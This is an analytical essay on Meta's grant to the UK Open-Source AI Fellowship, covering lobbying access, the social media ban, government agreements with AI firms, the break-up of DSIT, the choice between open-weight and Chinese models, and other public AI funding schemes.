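Meta also seems to have lost a smaller argument over who should check users' ages. *Meta wants millions of Britons to submit age checks* (Brown, 2026) reports that Meta executives met senior officials and Ofcom during the consultation and urged them to have age checks built into the operating systems of iPhones and Android phones. That would have moved much of the work, and probably much of the blame for mistakes, to Apple and Google. In December the government put the duty on the platforms instead.

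Some details could still change in Meta's favour. Self reports that a platform could escape the ban by dropping the features that trigger it, for example by replacing an infinite feed with a simple one. Instagram would have to change more than its feed, because the ban will also cover platforms that have both prominent ways to interact and features such as likes, disappearing stories or recommendation algorithms. Anna Sabine, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson, called the ban "riddled with loopholes" and pointed out that children could still scroll without an account. Ministers have promised regulations by May 2027 to stop companies offering features such as infinite feeds to people who are not logged in. If they dropped that promise after private meetings with Meta, that would be stronger evidence of influence than any that exists now. But TikTok would benefit too, so it would still be hard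 to link the change to the grant.

The ban is weaker evidence of whether the grant made ministers friendlier to Meta in 2025. Kyle launched the fellowship, Starmer and Liz Kendall announced the ban, and their successors, Andy Burnham and Lisa Nandy, set the date. The grant might have earned Kyle's goodwill without affecting the ministers who took over later. It is also impossible to observe what the government would have done without the grant. It might have acted sooner, although pressure from MPs and parents seems more than enough to explain both the change of mind and its timing.

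American technology companies also have the support of the US government, which has far more influence over Britain than a fellowship does. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes stalled negotiations between the two governments over Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax, which applies to social media companies among others. The United States has threatened tariffs of 100% on countries that introduce digital taxes. If Britain softens its rules for Meta, trade pressure is more likely to be the cause than $1 million for the Alan Turing Institute.

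The decision on AI and copyright also went against what AI developers wanted, though less clearly. The government had at first preferred to let them train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Kidron led the opposition in the House of Lords, where one peer told ministers to "stop listening to the large tech companies in America", according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. The minister, Baroness Jones, replied that it was "as unfair as it is unfounded" to claim that government only listened to big tech. In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for the opt-out without choosing a replacement.

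### Fifty meetings in two years

Greenwell's concern about access is easier to support, because Meta had fifty meetings in two years, roughly one a fortnight. But most of that access cannot be a result of the grant. If the two years ended around the time of the Guardian's report, about three-quarters of that period came before the July 2025 announcement. Kyle met Meta on 9 July 2024, within a week of Labour's election victory, according to a freedom of information release by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025). He met Amazon on the same day.

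Meta does not seem to have had more meetings than its peers either. Democracy for Sale found that ministers held 90 meetings with executives from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between July and December 2024, an average of 18 per company. Meta's 50 meetings in two years average between 12 and 13 every six months. The comparison is rough, since a new government holds many introductory meetings and the two counts may use different definitions of a meeting. It still suggests that Meta's access was normal for a company of its size, but it does not address the objection that all these companies meet ministers too often.

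Several counts are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Count | Who met whom | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ministers and Meta executives | two years |
| 90 | ministers and executives of five companies, including Meta | July to December 2024 |
| 161 | ministers or senior civil servants and technology executives or lobbyists | July to December 2024 |
| 15 | Kyle and seven companies, including Meta | January to March 2025 |
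| 16 | the prime minister's business adviser and six companies, including Meta | October 2024 to October 2025 |

The figure of 161 meetings comes from City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*, and the figure of 15 from Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025). The last row is the most awkward for the government. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* notes that political advisers do not have to declare their meetings with companies, so a total based on ministers' published diaries will leave those meetings out. Notes of Chandra's meetings suggest that Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised AI, data centres and the zones where the government wants to build them.

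Kyle's defence was that meeting technology companies is "how you deliver value for the public". That is a fair point, and some of the meetings were hardly favours. Starmer summoned executives to one in April 2026, for example, and a raw count of meetings does not distinguish it from a friendly lunch.

Showing that the grant gave Meta greater access to government would require evidence that its meetings increased after July 2025 compared with those of similar companies, or that a meeting with the fellowship on its agenda went on to discuss regulation. The scheme gives Meta an ordinary reason to talk to officials, since the institute named it as a partner in delivering the pilot. But Anthropic has closer daily contact with officials, because its staff work alongside civil servants on the assistant for job seekers, while the fellowship does not place Meta's staff in a similar role.

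### Dependence on Meta's models

Kidron's objection would hold even if nobody in government ever favoured Meta, because Britain would still rely on American companies for better models. Unnamed critics raised similar concerns at the launch in City AM's *Meta-backed fellowship puts open source in the firing line*. They argued that relying on a company with Meta's privacy record and market dominance complicated the government's hopes for sovereign AI. The newspaper warned that the government might replace one form of lock-in with another.

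Kaplan said openly that he wanted the fellows to persuade governments to use open models, and Meta can benefit from Llama's use without charging for it. Engineers who learn to work with a model in one department may choose it again in their next, and a model that a national security team trusts is easier to recommend to a bank.

The best evidence of whether the scheme promoted Llama would be how many of the fellows' tools run on it, whether the fellows compared it with other models first, and whether other departments then adopted it. There were fewer public signs of promotion by January 2026. The UK government named Llama when it launched the scheme but mentioned no model when it introduced the fellows. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president for policy, did not mention Llama or open source in his accompanying statement.

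Defenders of the scheme can also point out that an open tool can run on a model from one of Meta's rivals. A well-designed program connects to the language model in only one place, so an engineer can replace Llama with Google's Gemma by changing a few lines of code. The team would then have to test the tool again.

But this only addresses concerns about Meta, and Kidron was worried about Silicon Valley more broadly. A department that switches from Meta's Llama to Google's Gemma is still using a Californian company's model.

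### Agreements with other AI companies

Meta was a minor partner compared with other AI companies the government dealt with. In March 2026 the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government had signed memorandums of understanding on AI with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic. His list did not include Meta. Such memorandums set out plans to cooperate and are usually not binding.

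An MP had asked how many of DSIT's memorandums and service agreements were with companies based in the UK. Narayan gave no number in his answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) reproduces, but said that all five firms had "significant office presence or headquarters in the UK". That is true but evasive, since Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet, Cohere is Canadian, and the other three are American.

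| Company | Known arrangement | What Britain gets |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | grant to the Alan Turing Institute | specialists' salaries for a year |
| Anthropic | memorandum; assistant for job seekers | engineers' time and a service built on a closed model |
| Google | memorandum with Google DeepMind; separate agreement with Google Cloud | an automated research laboratory; cloud services and training |
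| OpenAI | memorandum | a larger research hub in London |
| NVIDIA | memorandum; investment in AI safety research | $250 million for research |
| Cohere | memorandum | no example in Narayan's answer |

Some items in the right-hand column did not result from the memorandum beside them. Narayan cited OpenAI's expansion and Google DeepMind's laboratory as signs that the firms were growing in Britain, but companies may well have planned such projects anyway.

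The Google Cloud agreement is the closest parallel to Meta's gift. City AM reported that Google would provide free cloud and AI services to public bodies, including the NHS, and campaigners warned that this risked handing over "the keys to the data kingdom". Google also aimed to help train up to 100,000 workers in AI and digital skills by 2030. Critics have more reason to worry about dependence on Google than on Meta, because free services on a supplier's own computers tie users to that supplier more than a downloaded model does. A hospital that moves its records to those computers must pay or move them again if the free offer ends.

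NVIDIA's investment drew the same objection in October 2026, when Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, reported fears that it could deepen Britain's reliance on American technology. The investment is 250 times the size of Meta's grant. According to Kirkwood, the technology companies that supported the wider UK-US technology agreement, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, announced a total of £31 billion of investment. If influence is proportional to funding, Meta's grant gave it very little.

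### Whether a gift escapes scrutiny

The form of the funding matters as well as its size, because gifts and purchases go through different checks. When a department buys software, it has to say what it needs, and rival suppliers can usually compete. Under the Procurement Act, it must also publish notices about many of its contracts. There is no such competition when Meta gives money to a charity that then lends specialists to the department. No other AI company had a public opportunity to bid to fund the fellowship or to have its model named in the launch announcement.

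In practice, the checks on purchases are weaker than they sound. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that some parts of government were publishing fewer notices than before the Act came into force. They might have been breaking the rules, or only not publishing voluntary notices for small contracts. He added that public bodies had not always met earlier transparency requirements, partly because their commercial teams were overstretched. He also said that officials often did not fully understand what they were buying or how a purchase would tie them to a supplier later. A gift probably receives less scrutiny than a contract, but the difference is smaller than the law alone suggests.

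The government's defenders can say that Meta's money went to an institute, not a department, and that the institute's trustees are responsible for how the charity spends it. This gives ministers only limited separation from the company, as Kyle's letter to the institute in July 2025 showed. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* shows that government grants and contracts supplied about three-quarters of the institute's income in 2024-25.

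The same accounts complicate the argument that the sum was small. The institute received about £780,000 in donations over the three years to March 2025. Meta's grant of about £728,000 would nearly match that total if the institute records it as a donation. The institute was running a deficit, so it would not want to annoy such a large donor.

Conflict-of-interest rules do not deal with this problem very well. The Alan Turing Institute's trustees declare their interests when they join, and the institute keeps a register that it reviews every year (Alan Turing Institute, 2025). A trustee who owned shares in Meta would presumably have to declare them. But these procedures concern trustees' private interests, so they would not cover a donor that has business before the government. The Charity Commission (2026) warned that trustees often fail to recognise even personal conflicts.

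MPs have reacted more sharply when one person holds two roles. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI action plan, planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it. Nobody has identified anyone in a comparable position in the Meta scheme.

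Neither Kaplan's post nor the institute's call for applicants sets limits on Meta's contact with the fellows or its part in choosing people and projects. The grant agreement may contain such limits. If it does, publishing them would be an easy way to answer the critics. Otherwise, the obvious way to find out is a freedom of information request, though that is slow. DSIT took about two months to answer the request about Kyle's meetings, and released only part of what the applicant had asked for.

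## The fellowship year: published work, new ministers and the supply of open models

By early December 2026 the fellows had about seven weeks left, and there was no sign yet of a finished tool. Searches for the scheme and the fellows by name across the web, news coverage, research papers and parliamentary answers found no code, users or test results. The searches did not cover i.AI's project pages and code repositories, the Alan Turing Institute's website or most of the fellows' university pages, so a tool could be public there without attracting much attention.

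The latest official mention found is from June. The UK government's *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026), published for a speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credits i.AI with bringing in experts from British universities to build open-source tools for public services, "from education to policing". It mentions neither Meta nor the institute. In January the government had been vague about who would host the fellows, so this is the best confirmation that at least some of them went to i.AI.

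The subjects had changed again, though. DSIT had never listed education among the fellows' tasks, and policing had come up only in Murray's broad remarks in January. The phrase is probably meant to suggest variety, so it doesn't show that the road-repair and defence projects had ended. It may also reflect what i.AI was already doing, since its *About us* page gives raising educational attainment as an example of the team's aims.

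Ten months is long enough to build a prototype. The Citizens Advice team had a first version of Caddy in four weeks, and the Turing Institute's researchers built their small health model in six weeks. Turning a prototype into something a council can rely on takes longer, about a year in Caddy's case. A defence team might already be using a fellow's tool and be unable to say so, and a fellow who improved one of i.AI's existing tools might appear publicly only as a name in the code's change history. The lack of public information is therefore weak evidence that the fellows have built nothing, but stronger evidence that none of their tools is in wide public use.

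The government could still keep its 2025 promise to open-source every use case by releasing everything in January. Code released that late would come with little evidence of how well it works. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) took about a year to get from early tests of Extract to a published evaluation, which was much less favourable than the tests. By the time anyone evaluates the fellows' tools, most of the fellows will probably be back at their universities, and i.AI's permanent staff will have to maintain the code. Permanent staff leave too, and i.AI lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the places where its former employees now work.

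### The end of DSIT

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister in July 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026). The fellows were almost halfway through their year.

The department's work went to three other departments. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the job of getting public bodies to use AI. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Science went to the business department, now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

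Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, chaired by Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gives the taskforce responsibility for the government's AI strategy and AI adoption across the public sector. Narayan leads the taskforce and now attends Cabinet. Vallance reports directly to the prime minister, while the taskforce as a whole reports to Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo.

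It is unclear which department i.AI now belongs to. The UK government's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* records that i.AI became part of GDS in January 2025, which suggests that it followed GDS to DCMS. But i.AI's purpose is to get AI into public services, and that responsibility went to the Cabinet Office. The government did not name i.AI in its fact sheet on the changes. The team survived, since it was still publishing accounts of Caddy and its other tools in September.

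The ministers who have spoken for the fellowship are now in different departments as well. Murray, who introduced the fellows, is at DCMS, and Narayan works from the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. If i.AI is in DCMS, a fellow's tool may need Murray's department to maintain it and Narayan's taskforce to persuade other departments to use it. It is also unclear which department is now responsible for DSIT's promise to publish, because the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* lists three successors but doesn't indicate which of them inherited the scheme.

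Neither the government nor the institute appears to have explained how the break-up affected the fellows. Their pay should have been safe, because their employers pay them and Meta's grant covers the cost. Access is a more likely problem, because a reorganisation can leave a fellow without a government login, permission to use a department's data or an official with the authority to approve a release.

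In The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*, Angela Hilton, a former GDS product lead, pointed out that the digital service's staff had belonged to three departments in three years, and warned that such moves cost money and badly affect delivery. The Institute for Government predicted uncertainty and a loss of focus, noting that DSIT had only just recovered from the previous reorganisation. Neither was writing about the fellowship, but its short term makes it more vulnerable to disruption than most government work, since a two-month delay takes up a sixth of a fellow's year.

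The institute may also face uncertainty, since it gets most of its income from government. Ben Johnson, a former adviser to several science ministers, told Times Higher Education to expect "a period of policy flux" after the change.

The taskforce could still help the fellows. Caddy and Consult spread slowly even after i.AI had shown they were useful, and a unit with the prime minister's backing might get a good tool into more departments. But the government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccines Taskforce of 2020, which is best known for buying vaccines early from several companies. Ministers say the lesson they drew from it was about clear accountability to the prime minister. If they also copy how it worked, they may prefer buying AI to building it.

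### Llama, Muse and the Chinese models

The choice of available models also changed during the year. When the fellows started, Meta's newest Llama model, Llama 4, was already more than nine months old. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with a new family name.

The licence may matter more to the fellows than any gain in quality. Muse Glimmer's licence doesn't have the restrictions in Llama's, and Meta cannot withdraw it from anyone who keeps to the terms.

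The new name doesn't affect the Llama files that departments already hold, which will run for as long as someone maintains the software around them. But an old model compares less well each time a better one comes out, and the fellows have to decide whether to switch. Even a small switch needs care. In the tests on Finnish hospital records, the newer of two large Llama models made about twice as many mistakes as the older one after the same four-bit compression.

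A fellow can make it much easier to switch models by keeping a good set of test cases, which may well stay useful for longer than the tool itself. With 300 documents and answers that experts have checked, a team can try a new model in an afternoon and see whether it does better. Without them, the team has to repeat most of the original evaluation or trust the developer's own scores.

Muse Glimmer also does not guarantee that Meta's next model will be open. Meta can publish the weights of one Muse model and withhold those of a stronger one. Kaplan's argument that open-source AI frees the government from overseas companies' closed systems holds for a model that a department has already downloaded. But to get a better one, the department depends on some overseas company still finding it worthwhile to give models away.

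Open-weight models increasingly come from Chinese companies, which now release the strongest ones. This is awkward for a scheme that ministers justified partly by national security. A Chinese model run on an isolated network has the same practical advantages as Llama. The main remaining danger is that someone planted a backdoor or a bias during training. That could happen with an American model too, but British security officials have more reason to suspect it of a company that answers to the Chinese state.

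Avoiding Chinese models can limit what teams with modest hardware are able to run. In the Finnish tests, Alibaba's compressed 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was slightly more accurate than Google's Gemma and needed little more than half the memory. A hospital with a large server would hardly notice the difference, but a team with a single 24 GB graphics processor could run Qwen but not Gemma. Both models are now fairly old, and the gap between the best Chinese and American models may have changed.

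Britain has restricted Chinese technology in government before. In November 2022 Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told departments to stop installing surveillance cameras at sensitive sites if the makers were subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which can oblige companies to help the country's spies. How far that reasoning extends to a downloaded model is debatable, because a file of weights on an isolated server cannot send data out, as a networked camera may. A ban would also be harder to apply to models. A British company could download Qwen, train it further and sell the result under its own name, and officials would have to decide whether it still counted as Chinese.

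Whether to use a Chinese model probably depends on the task. If a council used one to find potholes, inspectors would soon notice if it did the job badly. Translation from Chinese is a harder case. A Chinese model is likely to be especially good at the language, which Llama 3.3 does not officially support, but an intelligence agency would have to worry about how the developer had trained the model to treat subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

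A closed American model would not solve the sovereignty problem, because the department would still have a foreign supplier and would have no copy of the model to keep. The fellowship can make British officials better at choosing, testing and running other countries' models, which is part of sovereign capability. But training a competitive model from scratch would take far more people and computers than $1 million can pay for.

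### Other money for open-source AI

The government funded the development of new kinds of model in 2026. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, reported on two new research labs, which share about 80 times the value of Meta's grant. The lab led by University College London (UCL), the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, has an explicitly open-source purpose. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*, researchers from UCL, Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh want to develop open-source AI that runs on widely accessible hardware rather than in the vast data centres of the largest companies.

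A good British model that ran on an ordinary computer would suit several of the uses DSIT had in mind for the fellows, such as running on a paramedic's laptop or a small server in a defence building. It would also meet Kidron's objection about dependence on Silicon Valley, which no American model can do. But SOFAIR is a research project. Charlotte Deane, who runs UKRI's AI programme, described the labs' ideas as "bold" and "high-reward", and such research often fails. Any useful model will almost certainly come too late for the present fellows.

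The Open-Source AI Builder Fund is much closer to the fellowship in size. Narayan announced it in June for the best projects from a weekend hackathon that DSIT ran with NVIDIA. It consists of 160,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) on the AI Research Resource, the UK's public computing facilities for AI research. The government valued this at over £500,000, or a little more than £3 per GPU-hour.

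According to *Open Source AI Builder Pack* (Alford, 2026), each project gets 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours, so the fund can support 8 to 16 projects. The larger amount would keep eight large processors, the number Hugging Face recommends for fully retraining Muse Glimmer, running continuously for about 104 days. That is a lot for a small team. A team that only wanted to run a finished model for a few hundred users might need far less.

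The fund pays for computers but not for people's time, which is what the fellowship mainly pays for. i.AI's engineers mentor some of the winning teams, and the Mozilla charitable foundation has added £10,000 in cash. Alford describes the cash as split between the mentored teams, so if there were five, each would get about £2,000. A developer could not live on that for long and would probably have to work on the project in the evenings, while a fellow can spend a year on one with a salary of up to £85,000 covered.

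The hackathon did produce projects that the public can judge. Within days, the UK government had named four winners:

- Codeborough helps Londoners find the nearest library, toilet or polling station.
- WaitWise looks for NHS patients whose care has stalled while they are on a waiting list, then drafts letters to them and memos for their doctors.
- Stella finds grants and tax relief that small businesses have not claimed.
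- NeMo-Ray uses satellites to keep emergency communications working when mobile masts fail.

The teams built these prototypes in a single weekend, and the government published no test results for them. They also had an easier start than the fellows, because they used open data from the City of London and did not need secret documents. NeMo-Ray tackles a problem DSIT had suggested for the fellows in July 2025, which is how to help emergency crews when the network goes down. It restores the connection, so a crew could still look up live information, whereas an offline model would keep working even if the satellite link also failed.

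Companies had an interest in this scheme too. NVIDIA sells the processors that most AI developers use, and it helped to host an event whose prize was time on processors. Anyone who objects to Meta funding a fellowship that might spread the use of Llama has similar reason to question NVIDIA's role, although the prize came from a public computing resource.

The package also included a board of ten developers under 30, chaired by Narayan, to advise on DSIT's work with the open-source community. The board was still "coming soon" when Alford described it on 19 June, and a month later DSIT no longer existed.

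The government has put more money into companies than into open tools. In August it opened the first competitions under a £100 million scheme to buy AI research and development from British start-ups (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). One of the four competitions is for the Ministry of Defence, which wants to connect its data securely with advanced AI. The winners keep the intellectual property they create so that they can sell their products elsewhere. The Sovereign AI Fund is larger, at around £500 million. Its methods include investment in companies, access to public computers and help with winning government contracts, according to Narayan's answer to an MP in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026).

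| Scheme | Value | What it pays for | Who can use the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Fellowship | about £728,000, from Meta | specialists' time in government | anyone, if the government keeps its 2025 promise |
| Builder Fund | over £500,000 | computing time for hackathon teams | anyone, since the projects are open source |
| Oxford and UCL labs | £60 million | university research | anyone, for SOFAIR's open-source technology |
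| AI procurement scheme | £100 million | products from British start-ups | customers of the companies |
| Sovereign AI Fund | about £500 million | investment and other support for British AI companies | depends on the company |

The bottom two rows may overlap, because the government describes the procurement scheme as part of Sovereign AI's support, so adding them together could count some money twice. They also follow a different idea of sovereignty from the fellowship. A start-up that wins the defence competition can keep its code secret and charge for every copy, and the government gets a British supplier whose profits and staff are more likely to stay in the country. If a fellow builds a similar tool, any department, council or foreign government can use it for free, but no company has a commercial reason to keep it working after January.
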